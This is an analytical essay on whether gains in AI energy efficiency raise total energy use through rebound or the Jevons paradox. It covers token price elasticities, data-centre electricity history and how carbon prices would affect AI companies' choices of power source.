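In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use. Many people who worried that coal would run short hoped better engines would make it last, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas". Efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so more industries could afford it. In his best example, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet their total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

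Jevons was too gloomy about coal in general. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) notes that John Maynard Keynes found his argument "over-strained and exaggerated". But economists returned to his point about efficiency after the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments began to regulate energy use. Daniel Khazzoom, in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances* (1980), argued that engineers overestimated the savings from standards because they ignored the extra use that lower running costs would encourage. The British economist Leonard Brookes argued more broadly that efficiency gains raise a whole country's energy use by helping its economy grow.

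In 1992, Harry Saunders gave the name "Khazzoom–Brookes postulate" to the claim that efficiency gains raise total energy use, and used standard models of economic growth to find the conditions under which it holds. He showed that the claim is possible in theory, but whether it is true of a particular technology has to be measured. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) reviews this literature before applying it to computing.

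### Rebound is not the same as backfire

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year and engineers expect an upgrade to save 20. If the upgrade saves only 14, extra use has cancelled 6 of the expected 20, a rebound effect of 30 per cent. If the data centre instead uses 104 after the upgrade, the rebound is 120 per cent. Economists call a rebound above 100 per cent backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

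Writers on AI often use "rebound effect" and "Jevons paradox" interchangeably. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, gives the second as another name for the first. The difference matters to a regulator because an efficiency standard with a 30 per cent rebound still delivers most of its expected savings, while one that triggers the Jevons paradox raises total energy use.

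Rebound is direct when people use more of the service that became cheaper, as when a company pays less for each chatbot answer and asks for more answers. It is indirect when they spend the money or time they save on something else that uses energy. *Expert Assessment* gives the example of a household robot whose owner travels in the time it frees up. Economy-wide rebound is the total, including the effects of lower prices and faster growth on every other industry. Direct rebound is by far the easiest to calculate.

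### The arithmetic of direct rebound

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Two numbers determine the direct rebound when each token takes less energy. One is the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in use when the price falls by 1 per cent. The other is s, the share of the cost of a token that falls along with the energy. For a small gain, the calculation has four steps:

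1. Energy per token falls by a small fraction x, and so does the share s of the cost. The cost of a token therefore falls by s × x.
2. If competition passes the saving on to customers, they use ε × s × x more tokens.
3. Total energy use is tokens times energy per token, so it falls by x − (ε × s × x).
4. Engineers expected a saving of x. The part that extra use cancels, as a share of x, is

**rebound = ε × s**

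Efficiency gains raise total energy use, an outcome called backfire, only if ε × s exceeds 1, where ε is the price elasticity of demand and s is energy's share of the cost. Even elastic demand, meaning an elasticity above 1, does not produce backfire if energy is a small enough part of the cost. Any response to price produces some rebound, although *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) lists elastic demand as a condition for direct rebound.

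For a large gain, with a constant elasticity, the formula becomes

**new energy use ÷ old energy use = (1 − x) × (1 − s × x)^(−ε)**

One published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1.11. If energy makes up 10 per cent of the cost of a token, halving the energy per token with nothing else changed lowers the cost by only 5 per cent. At that elasticity, customers would use about 6 per cent more tokens, so total energy use would fall by 47 per cent instead of 50.

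Now suppose a new chip or better software halves every cost of producing a token, including hardware. The price halves, customers use 2.16 times as many tokens, and total energy use rises by 8 per cent. The result differs from the first case because s is 100 per cent instead of 10 per cent, while the energy saving per token and the elasticity are the same.

| Elasticity | Energy use if only energy per token halves | Energy use if every cost halves |
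|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −49% | −29% |
| 0.7 | −48% | −19% |
| 1.11 | −47% | +8% |
| 2 | −45% | +100% |

The elasticity has little effect on the results in the middle column, but in the last column it determines whether total energy use falls or doubles. Energy's share of the cost has more effect on the middle column. Hull and Sattath use 40 per cent as an illustration for useful computing. At that share and an elasticity of 1.11, halving only the energy used per computation would reduce total energy use by 36 per cent, which is still a large saving.

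### Cooling rules and better chips

A limit on PUE lowers little besides energy costs. Cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves 25 per cent of a building's electricity. If electricity is 10 per cent of the cost of computing and operators pass on the saving, computing becomes 2.5 per cent cheaper. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.11, total electricity use still falls by about 23 per cent.

Even that overstates the rebound, because better cooling costs money. Jevons warned readers not to overlook the higher cost of buying and maintaining an improved engine. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes a breakthrough that costs nothing from an improvement that a regulation forces on companies. If the better cooling costs as much as the electricity it saves, computing gets no cheaper and there is no direct rebound. If it costs more, computing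 becomes more expensive and people use slightly less of it.

Unlike better cooling, better chips and software usually reduce several costs at once. A chip that does twice as much work per watt often does more work per dollar too, and software that needs half the arithmetic frees half the chips. These gains are the most likely to raise total energy use, but AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make them even without regulation. A chip standard adds only the gains that companies would not have made anyway, which are probably more expensive and cause less rebound. Growth that follows from cheaper chips is therefore a poor argument against a rule on cooling.

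### When power is the limit

The arithmetic assumes that a company can buy as much electricity as it wants, but many can't. *Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) argues that the power a site can obtain, rather than its number of chips, may limit how many tokens it produces. When power is the limit, more efficient software increases the site's output without new construction.

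In the earlier example, better cooling made room for 6 more megawatts of servers at a site with a 100-megawatt connection. If customers are waiting, the operator fills that room at once. The site still draws 100 megawatts, so the rebound is exactly 100 per cent whatever the elasticity, and it can't be higher because the connection is full.

Shortages of computing capacity are common at the moment. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Alphabet's chief executive as saying in the second quarter of 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained", and Amazon's as expecting a shortage of capacity through 2027. Where capacity is short, an efficiency rule would do little to reduce electricity use in the near term, but it would allow more computing for the same emissions.

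Over a longer period, efficiency gains could raise or lower total energy use. If existing sites can serve more customers, companies may need fewer new ones. But a megawatt that produces more tokens also earns more money, which makes it worth paying for another grid connection or on-site gas turbines. The current power shortage is temporary, and without it the rebound would occur.

### Evidence from homes, cars and whole economies

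Direct rebound is usually modest where economists have measured it well. Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009), in *Empirical Estimates of the Direct Rebound Effect*, concluded that it was probably below 30 per cent for most household energy uses in rich countries. Lucas Davis found that households that received free efficient washing machines in a Kansas field trial washed only 5.6 per cent more clothes (*Durable Goods and Residential Demand for Energy and Water*, 2008).

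For American cars, Small and Van Dender estimated a long-run rebound of 22 per cent from 1966 to 2001 (*Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, 2007). At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, it was only about 11 per cent. As people grew richer, the cost of fuel mattered less to them relative to travel time.

Poorer households can respond much more strongly. In *Cash for Coolers* (2014), Davis, Fuchs and Gertler examined a Mexican programme that helped people replace old appliances. New refrigerators cut households' electricity use by 8 per cent, about a quarter of what the programme's designers had predicted, and new air conditioners increased it. Many of the air conditioners' owners had previously been too hot. The Indian factories that used more electricity after receiving energy advice may be similar, because they too had plenty of unmet demand.

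AI resembles air conditioners more than washing machines. A family has only so many dirty clothes, and a driver has only so many hours, but a software agent can use millions of tokens without taking any of its owner's time. Many possible uses of AI are also still too expensive. These are reasons to expect a larger rebound for AI than for most household appliances, though they don't show how much larger.

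Estimates for whole economies are higher. Brockway, Sorrell and co-authors (2021) reviewed 33 studies. Twenty-one used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices across an economy adjust until supply matches demand in every market. University of Sussex's *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (2021) reports that these 21 studies gave an average rebound of 58 per cent and a median of 55. The other twelve averaged 71 per cent. With a 58 per cent rebound, a saving of 100 gigawatt-hours in data centres would reduce energy use across the economy by 42 gigawatt-hours.

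The averages combine very different results. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes one model in which the rebound from a 5 per cent efficiency gain grows from 30 per cent in the short run to 50 per cent in the long run, and another that gives a rebound of 87 per cent for Spain. These models estimate rebound rather than observe it directly, and their results depend heavily on how easily the modeller assumes companies can use energy in place of labour and machinery. Brockway and Sorrell call their averages a "crude indicator" and acknowledge in their summary for the University of Sussex that economy-wide rebound is extremely difficult to measure.

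About a decade before that review, the energy researchers Amory Lovins, Michael Levi and David Goldstein answered the journalist David Owen, who had blamed rising energy use on efficiency. According to RMI, the American energy institute where Lovins was chief scientist, they accepted that rebound was real but thought Owen had mistaken the effects of rising wealth for rebound. As people get richer, they buy more air conditioners, including inefficient ones. This objection applies to anyone who infers rebound from rising total energy use, but it does not refute the model studies, which try to hold other causes constant.

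### The data-centre plateau

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* that computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6 per cent.

Companies closed wasteful server rooms and moved their work to large cloud data centres with much lower PUEs. At the same time, virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several, reduced the number of idle servers, and processors and storage needed less energy for the same work. Forecasts that ignored such gains proved too high. In *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming* (1999), Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to expect that half of America's electricity would soon go to the digital economy.

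The plateau ended gradually. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workloads grew by 340 per cent between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use grew by 20 to 70 per cent. Energy per workload must have fallen by 61 to 73 per cent, but that was no longer enough to keep total energy use flat. In the United States, data centres' consumption rose from about 60 TWh a year in the mid-2010s to 176 TWh in 2023, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

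One reason is that some of the savings could be made only once. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* points out that the PUE of the largest data centres has levelled off at around 1.1. Moving work from a building with a PUE of 2.0 to one at 1.1 saves 45 per cent of its electricity. From 1.1, even perfect cooling could save only another 9 per cent. Meanwhile, new demand from AI grew faster than chips improved.

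Both sides cite this history. It shows that computing can grow rapidly without raising energy use much, and that a plateau in energy use can end. But we cannot tell from it how much efficiency gains contributed to the growth in computing.

### How much more AI do people buy when it gets cheaper?

Many writers assume that demand for AI is elastic. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Pass (2026) expects elastic demand because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) asserts that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. Neither work estimates an elasticity.

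The usual evidence that efficiency gains raise total energy use is how fast AI use has grown. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed rose by 450 per cent (Fortune, 2026). If the lower cost were the only cause, the elasticity of demand would be about 2.5, and halving every cost would nearly triple energy use. But Bain also attributes the growth to companies moving to better models and to agents that use more tokens per request to carry out complex tasks. People would have bought more of these improved products even if the price of a token had not changed.

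A better method is to compare prices for the same product. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They first compare different models on the same day and get an elasticity of 0.55. This estimate is probably too low, because good models are both expensive and popular, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

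The elasticity rises to 1.08 for open models, which anyone may run. Many providers sell access to exactly the same open model at different prices, so differences in quality can't distort the comparison. Also allowing for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity gives an estimate of 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could easily be below 1.

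Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox does not hold in the short run, even though they find an elasticity above 1, because their figure measures what happens when one provider becomes cheaper than its rivals. Suppose ten providers each sell 100 tokens, and one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 111. If 8 of the extra tokens come from the other nine providers, the market has grown by only 3. When all ten make the same cut, as they would after a general gain in efficiency, none of them can take customers from the others. Each sells about 3 per cent more, so the market-wide elasticity is 0.3.

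The 3 and the 8 are invented because nobody has measured the real split. But some of the response must come from switching, so the market-wide elasticity is lower than 1.11. Some of the switching may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper providers unless the customer chooses one. The 8 per cent rise in the earlier example is therefore probably too high for the short run.

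Demirer and colleagues leave open whether AI use responds more to price in the long run. A company may need a year or more to redesign its work around cheap AI, and until then a price cut has little effect on how much AI it uses. The researchers think the huge growth in token use fits this explanation. Daily price differences between providers can't measure such slow changes.

A newer analysis of the same marketplace, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), gives a wider range of elasticities. Comparing versions of models, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, yields an estimate of about 0.7. Changes in the list price of the same version suggest 0.87, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 1.49. Sellers' profit margins imply a higher elasticity, roughly 1.4 to 1.9, because a company whose customers barely respond to price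 would gain by charging more. All of these figures describe competition between versions, and again include customers who switch.

| What the researchers compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Models on OpenRouter, with no adjustment for quality | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Models on OpenRouter, adjusted for capability and other features | about 0.7 |
| One version before and after a change in its list price | 0.87 |
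| Providers of the same open model | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Sellers' profit margins | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Cloud computing in 2013 | 1.2 |
| Cloud computing in recent studies | 0.5 to 0.94 |

The lowest figure comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens. It treats the weak link between price and use as a sign that customers care little about price, but this comparison has the same flaw as Demirer and colleagues' first estimate, but worse. Hull and Sattath collected the cloud estimates, which concern rented computers in general. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, is the source of the older estimate and also found that companies buying their own servers hardly responded to price.

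If prices fall across the whole market, a short-run elasticity between 0.3 and 0.9 seems most likely. Halving every cost of a token would then reduce energy use by 7 to 38 per cent. Over several years the elasticity could well be above 1, but none of these studies can confirm it.

### A sale on OpenRouter

Price cuts on two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, created something close to a natural experiment in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that a sale from 27 July to 14 August, combined with a permanent cut in list prices on 30 July, made Terra 60 per cent cheaper and Luna 90 per cent cheaper. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of a third model, Sol, whose price did not change, rose by only 11 per cent.

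Taken at face value, these numbers imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. But the two models' combined share of all tokens on the platform grew from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, with about three-quarters of that gain coming from rival laboratories' models and most of the rest from OpenAI's other models. Moving a task from a rival's model to Luna does not necessarily increase total computing.

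Market shares don't show how much of the use was new, because they always add up to 100 per cent. A rival can lose share even if it sells as many tokens as before, and OpenRouter reports that most of the large developers sold more tokens during the sale, although Anthropic did not. Some of the new tokens may have come from customers who previously bought directly from OpenAI. The comparison period is also poor, because the models launched on 9 July and customers were still discovering them.

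OpenRouter found that 32 per cent of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the sale were still using them in the six days after it. Daily use of the two models was higher in those six days than during the sale. That suggests a lasting change in habits, but customers were still paying less than the original price because the cuts in list prices remained.

A price cut is also an imperfect measure of an efficiency gain, because a company that wants customers may cut its prices by more than its costs. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits better models and software for permanent price cuts of 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. The two specific gains it quantifies are much smaller than 80 per cent: a 20 per cent cut in the cost of serving a model, and a gain of more than 15 per cent in the efficiency of generating tokens. OpenAI also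 says that it needs both more computing capacity and more efficient use of it, so it does not expect the gains to shrink its data centres.

### Growth beside efficiency

Researchers who worry about rebound also argue that efficiency claims mislead the public, even if nobody knows the elasticity of demand. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) criticise a prediction by Google researchers that the carbon footprint of training AI would "plateau, then shrink". They think it more likely that cheaper AI will spread into more products and increase the total footprint. They also accept that earlier alarms about computing's energy use proved false, and call for better data from companies.

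Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, propose five tests for claims that data centres are becoming sustainable: whether the company measures total use or only a ratio such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), what it leaves out, what it does with the savings, whether it has moved the harm elsewhere, and whether any binding rule limits the total. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix all report better efficiency alongside continued expansion. Gujral and colleagues say such claims begin to "function as greenwashing" when companies present efficiency as sustainability while their total use grows.

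This is a fair criticism of the companies' reports. An operator with a PUE of 1.1 has shown that it cools its servers well, but not whether its emissions are falling. However, the tests do not show that efficiency caused the growth. A company whose sales would have doubled anyway would fail them even if efficiency had halved its electricity bill.

Total computing and electricity use in data centres in 2010 and 2018 are consistent with a rebound anywhere from zero to 107 per cent, depending on how much computing would have grown without efficiency gains. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 84 per cent over that period. If computing would have grown just as much without that improvement, the rebound was zero, and without it data centres would have used more than six times as much electricity. If all the growth happened because computing became more efficient, the rebound was 107 per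 cent, which means the improvement slightly raised total electricity use.

Zhang and colleagues report that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70 per cent a year, but the average price customers paid fell by only 17 per cent a year. If price alone explained the growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.9 by the first measure and 19 by the second. An elasticity of 19 is implausibly high, so most of the growth must have come from better models, new kinds of software and the platform's own popularity.

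Rebound is even harder to estimate for training, because developers rather than customers decide how much of it to do. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that the footprint of training has grown despite better chips and algorithms, and interprets this as rebound. This is plausible, because a developer that spends a fixed budget on electricity and chips will do twice as much computing when the cost of computing halves, which is a rebound of 100 per cent. But budgets have also grown as investors put more money into AI, and some of that growth would have happened even if chips had not become more efficient. None of the elasticities in the table covers training.

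### The extra use is worth something

Rebound consists of people doing things they find useful. The Mexican families who used more electricity, for example, had cooler homes. A regulator who counts only the lost energy savings will treat a hospital's new diagnostic tool the same as spam.

Hull and Sattath give an example that counts both the extra electricity use and the benefit to users. They imagine a cryptocurrency that replaces its otherwise useless puzzles with computations that AI companies can use. The payment that miners already receive then subsidises useful computing and makes it cheaper. The example assumes quite elastic demand and counts only electricity costs. Users originally spend $24 million a year on useful computing, and miners spend $6 million on puzzles. After the switch, the puzzles disappear, but the extra useful computing raises the total electricity bill from $30 million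 to $36 million. Electricity use rises by 20 per cent, a case of backfire, but users are $5 million better off.

Society gains only if the extra $6 million of electricity causes less than 83 cents of pollution damage per dollar spent on it. Muller's estimates for American data centres imply about 75 cents of damage per dollar at the average commercial price, so the change would be slightly worthwhile on average. It would not be worthwhile in states where the damage exceeds the price of the electricity. On a clean grid, people could be much better off even with a large backfire.

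### How a price or a cap limits rebound

A carbon price discourages the part of the rebound that does more harm than good. Suppose again that a new chip halves every cost of a token, the elasticity is 1.11 and electricity is 10 per cent of the cost. A charge equal to Muller's average damage would raise the price of each token by about 7.5 per cent. This would deter roughly a seventh of the extra token use, leaving total energy use almost unchanged instead of 8 per cent higher. The remaining extra use is worth more to customers than the damage it does. A carbon price also encourages cleaner generation, so each kilowatt-hour of rebound causes fewer emissions.

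Under a binding cap on power plants' emissions, rebound raises the price of permits but not the plants' total emissions. An efficiency standard that saves electricity does not lower the total either, because of the waterbed effect. But the standard makes the cap cheaper to meet, which may persuade a government to tighten the cap.

A tax on AI use could also limit rebound. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) considers the objection that a tax on each token would suppress the extra demand that efficiency creates, and suggests delaying the tax until AI has transformed the economy. For climate policy, suppressing that demand would be the purpose of the tax. But like a flat electricity tax, it would not vary with the source of the power, and it would give developers no reason to reduce the energy used per token.

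### The data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be an experiment on prices. A large AI provider could charge randomly chosen business customers less for a year and record how much AI they used from every supplier, to separate new use from switching from other suppliers. The experiment would have to last long enough for companies to change how they work. A second version could vary the price of computing for training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not come from such an experiment.

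Researchers would also need to convert tokens into energy, and the energy used per token depends on the model and the task. Developers know how much energy each model uses and how much of a price cut reflects lower costs rather than competition for customers, but they rarely publish either.

The rebound from cooling rules would be easier to measure. Germany's limits for existing data centres apply only above a certain size. If the current reform keeps the limits, researchers could compare sites just above that size with similar ones just below it, and see whether the regulated sites ran more servers after improving their cooling. Researchers would need each site's total electricity use and the part used by its computing equipment, before and after the limits took effect. Both figures are already collected in the EU database, and officials could give researchers confidential access to them.

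## Would a carbon price change what AI companies do?

A carbon price reduces emissions only if it changes someone's decisions. Sceptics argue that AI companies earn so much from computing, and are so short of power, that they would pay the charge and carry on as before.

A moderate carbon price would probably barely reduce the amount of computing, as sceptics argue. But AI companies and their suppliers also choose where their electricity comes from, and even $50 a tonne could change some of those decisions.

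### The bill for a gigawatt

A site that draws 1 gigawatt continuously from gas plants for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, generating that electricity emits about 3.5 million tonnes. At $50 a tonne, the carbon charge would be about $175 million a year.

Building and equipping the site costs far more. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The brokerage Bernstein puts the cost at about $35 billion and Nvidia at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

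Comparing this cost with a yearly charge requires spreading it over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI does this in a model of a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of servers. It turns each purchase into a yearly payment that includes the return investors expect, then adds power, maintenance, staff and taxes. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, but it falls to $7 billion if the chips last seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last three. The $175 million charge is about 2 per cent of the $8.5 billion. The true share would be slightly lower, because the servers in the model run at 71 per cent of capacity on average, so the site draws only about 0.8 gigawatts even with cooling.

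Electricity is a small share of costs. At the model's price of $83 per megawatt-hour, the site spends roughly $590 million a year on power, or 7 per cent of its total costs. *Power Hungry*, a 2025 IMF study by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, estimates that electricity makes up 13 to 15 per cent of costs at companies that only run data centres, whose tenants often own the chips. At large technology companies that develop and sell AI, the share rose from 0.8 per cent in 2019 to about 1.6 per cent in 2023. A carbon price that raised the cost of power by a quarter would therefore add more than 3 per cent to a data-centre company's costs and 0.4 per cent to a technology company's.

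A carbon price would add very little to the cost of a single answer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, updated July 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Generating that electricity from gas emits 0.24 grams of carbon dioxide, which would add about a thousandth of a cent at a price of $50 a tonne. Someone who sent 20 messages a day would cost the company an extra 9 cents a year. The charge is larger for video. *AI Data Centers and Electricity Demand* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a measurement of 90 watt-hours for one short video, for which the charge would be about a fifth of a cent.

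### Would companies compute less?

If the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI is between 0.3 and 0.9, as the token studies suggest, a 2 per cent rise in cost would reduce use by less than 2 per cent. Where customers are already waiting for capacity, it might not reduce use at all.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude, in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, that policies based on price alone would have limited effect. They added an AI sector to a long-run model of the American energy system. Varying the sector's price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed its electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. When they assumed that demand for AI rises faster with income, its electricity use in mid-century was about 150 per cent higher.

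This is weaker evidence against a carbon price than it sounds. Kim and colleagues varied how strongly customers respond to prices, but none of their scenarios includes a carbon price. They also took their main elasticities from studies of internet services, so the weak response is partly an assumption.

A carbon price might also lead companies to replace old chips sooner. *CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that specialised AI data centres have a commercial reason to replace their hardware about every six years. An extra $87 a tonne would make a five-year cycle worthwhile, and a four-year cycle would take $512, while the paper puts the average carbon price worldwide at $32. Chips improve quickly, so on a fossil-heavy grid the savings from earlier replacement could be large, but only if the operator retires the old chips. An operator that kept them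 running to serve more customers would use more electricity than before.

### When clean power becomes cheaper than gas

A charge that is 2 per cent of a data centre's costs is a much larger share of a power plant's. At $50 a tonne, gas power costs an extra $20 per megawatt-hour, which can decide whether a developer builds a gas plant or something else. The carbon price at which the two cost the same is

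**switching price = (cost of clean power − cost of gas power) / 0.4**

with both costs in dollars per megawatt-hour. The investment bank Lazard publishes widely used estimates of what power from new plants costs over their lives. In Lazard's *LCOE+* (2026), wind and solar remain the cheapest new sources in the United States even without subsidies. Utility Dive reports its ranges as $51 to $129 for efficient gas plants, $40 to $98 for solar, $37 to $99 for onshore wind and $175 to $255 for nuclear. The low-end costs with storage below come from TaiyangNews' *Lazard*, and the geothermal figure from the bank's 2025 edition.

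| Source | Low-end cost per MWh | Switching price against a new gas plant ($51) | Switching price against an existing gas plant ($30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $37 | none needed | $18 |
| Solar | $40 | none needed | $25 |
| Wind with storage | $49 | none needed | $48 |
| Solar with storage | $61 | $25 | $78 |
| Geothermal | $66 | $38 | $90 |
| Nuclear | $175 | $310 | $363 |

The last column assumes that an existing plant spends $30 per megawatt-hour on fuel and upkeep. Its owner has already paid to build it and will keep running it as long as the price of power covers fuel and upkeep. Displacing an existing gas plant therefore takes a higher carbon price than preventing a new one. Legal Planet's *Making the Most of Data Centers* notes that efficient gas plants can run for up to 45 years, so a carbon price introduced after the current building boom will achieve less.

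The table makes clean power look easier to use than it is. A data centre needs electricity all night and through windless weeks, but the batteries assumed in such estimates typically last only a few hours. Covering every hour takes far more storage, a mix of sources or a backup plant. Costs also vary a lot by place. Where solar costs $98 and gas $51, the switching price is almost $120 a tonne.

But an operator could replace just part of its gas power. Suppose the 1-gigawatt site already has its own gas plant and could add a solar farm for $40 per megawatt-hour. With no carbon price, the solar power would cost more than the $30 per megawatt-hour it would save on gas. Above a carbon price of $25 a tonne, the farm is worth building just to burn less gas in the daytime. A 1-gigawatt solar farm averaging a quarter of its maximum output would cut the site's emissions by about 0.9 million tonnes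 a year, without any change in its computing. At a carbon price just under $50 a tonne, new wind power with storage also becomes cheaper than running the gas plant.

On a shared grid, emissions can fall even if AI companies ignore the carbon price, because power companies respond to it. Thorbecke describes a Mississippi utility that kept a coal plant open in 2025 to meet rising demand, though it had planned to retire the plant. A $50 carbon price would add about $46 per megawatt-hour to that plant's costs and $20 to a gas plant's, which would give the utility a reason to close the coal plant, or at least run it less.

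### The same sums at a higher price

A price of $50 a tonne may be well below the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. Bogmans and colleagues use $39, the median of 147 published studies. Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025) describes that figure as far lower than many economists and scientists would accept. According to the review that supplied the median, the published studies were biased downwards, and its own adjusted average was $283. Muller's $190 lies between the two.

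| Carbon price per tonne | Yearly charge on the 1-gigawatt site | Share of $8.5 billion yearly cost | Added to gas power, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $175 million | 2% | $20 |
| $85 | $298 million | 4% | $34 |
| $190 | $666 million | 8% | $76 |
| $283 | $992 million | 12% | $113 |

At a carbon price of $190, the charge exceeds the whole electricity bill in Epoch AI's model. With the same elasticities as before, an 8 per cent rise in cost would reduce the use of AI by roughly 2 to 7 per cent, if companies stayed on gas and passed on the cost. Few would stay on gas if they had the choice, since power from a new gas plant would cost at least $127 per megawatt-hour. At good sites, geothermal and solar with storage would be cheaper than even an existing gas plant. New nuclear plants would still be too expensive, and even a carbon price of $283 would only bring them close to the cost of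 gas. PV Tech (2026) reports BloombergNEF estimates of $258 per megawatt-hour for nuclear and $102 for gas, which imply that nuclear would match gas at a carbon price of $390.

### Speed, queues and scarce equipment

Developers are already choosing gas in places where wind or solar would be cheaper. Utility Dive quotes Lazard's finding that companies have announced many more gas plants even though the cost of gas power is at a 15-year high. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because another $20 might not stop companies that are already willing to pay extra for gas.

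AI companies choose gas mainly because it lets them open data centres quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Gas turbines can go almost anywhere and run day and night, whereas wind and solar farms may need new transmission lines. Ostrovsky reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days.

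By a rough calculation, each month of delay at the 1-gigawatt site loses about $700 million if the chips are already bought and the computing is worth what it costs to provide. Fifteen years of carbon charges at $50 a tonne come to $2.6 billion, so if a company could avoid them by waiting for clean power at the same price, the wait would be worthwhile only if it were shorter than four months. At $190 a tonne, the charges total $10 billion and the longest worthwhile wait is about 14 months. The cost of delay is lower if the company can order its chips later, and higher if it expects to lose customers permanently to a rival. But if a grid connection takes three or four years, no carbon price in use today would make the wait worthwhile.

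A company could instead start with turbines and use them less once it has a grid connection, solar panels or batteries. Data centres' reliance on non-renewable power has risen from roughly 60 per cent in 2020 to 65 per cent in 2026, but Ostrovsky thinks it may fall towards 2030 as more sites connect to the grid. A carbon price would give data centre owners a reason to switch off their turbines once connected, instead of running them for decades.

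Shortages limit every option for now. TaiyangNews reports that gas turbines are scarce too, which reduces gas's advantage in speed. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) models the American grid with connection backlogs and limited gas equipment, and finds that higher demand from data centres hardly changes how much capacity companies build before 2030. In its model, companies have more options in the 2030s, and by 2035 the extra demand raises the power sector's emissions by 6 to 13 per cent. A carbon price introduced now would at first mostly affect how companies run existing plants, and then what they build in the 2030s.

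Contracts slow the response further. Legal Planet describes an agreement under which the utility Entergy will build three gas plants to supply a Meta data centre in Louisiana. If a long contract fixes the price of power, the plant's owner pays any new carbon charge and the data centre's operator has no reason to change. If the contract passes the charge on, the operator pays more but may still have to buy the power. The charge therefore most affects companies that have not yet signed, and they will take it seriously only if they expect it to survive the next election.

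### On-site turbines and free permits

Unlike a carbon tax on fuel, a permit market covers on-site turbines only if its rules include them. The European Union's market includes sites whose combustion equipment can burn fuel at a combined rate of more than 20 megawatts. A gigawatt of gas turbines burns more than 2 gigawatts of fuel, so a large AI site with its own gas plant would have to buy permits.

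The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative leaves larger gaps. Its model rule, which member states adapt, covers individual generators of 25 megawatts or more, so a developer could avoid it by installing several 20-megawatt turbines. The rule also lets states exempt generators whose permits limit them to sending no more than a tenth of their output to the grid, which could include a turbine that serves only a data centre. States could close both gaps by counting all the generators at a site together and removing the exemption. Most American states have no carbon price that would apply to on-site turbines.

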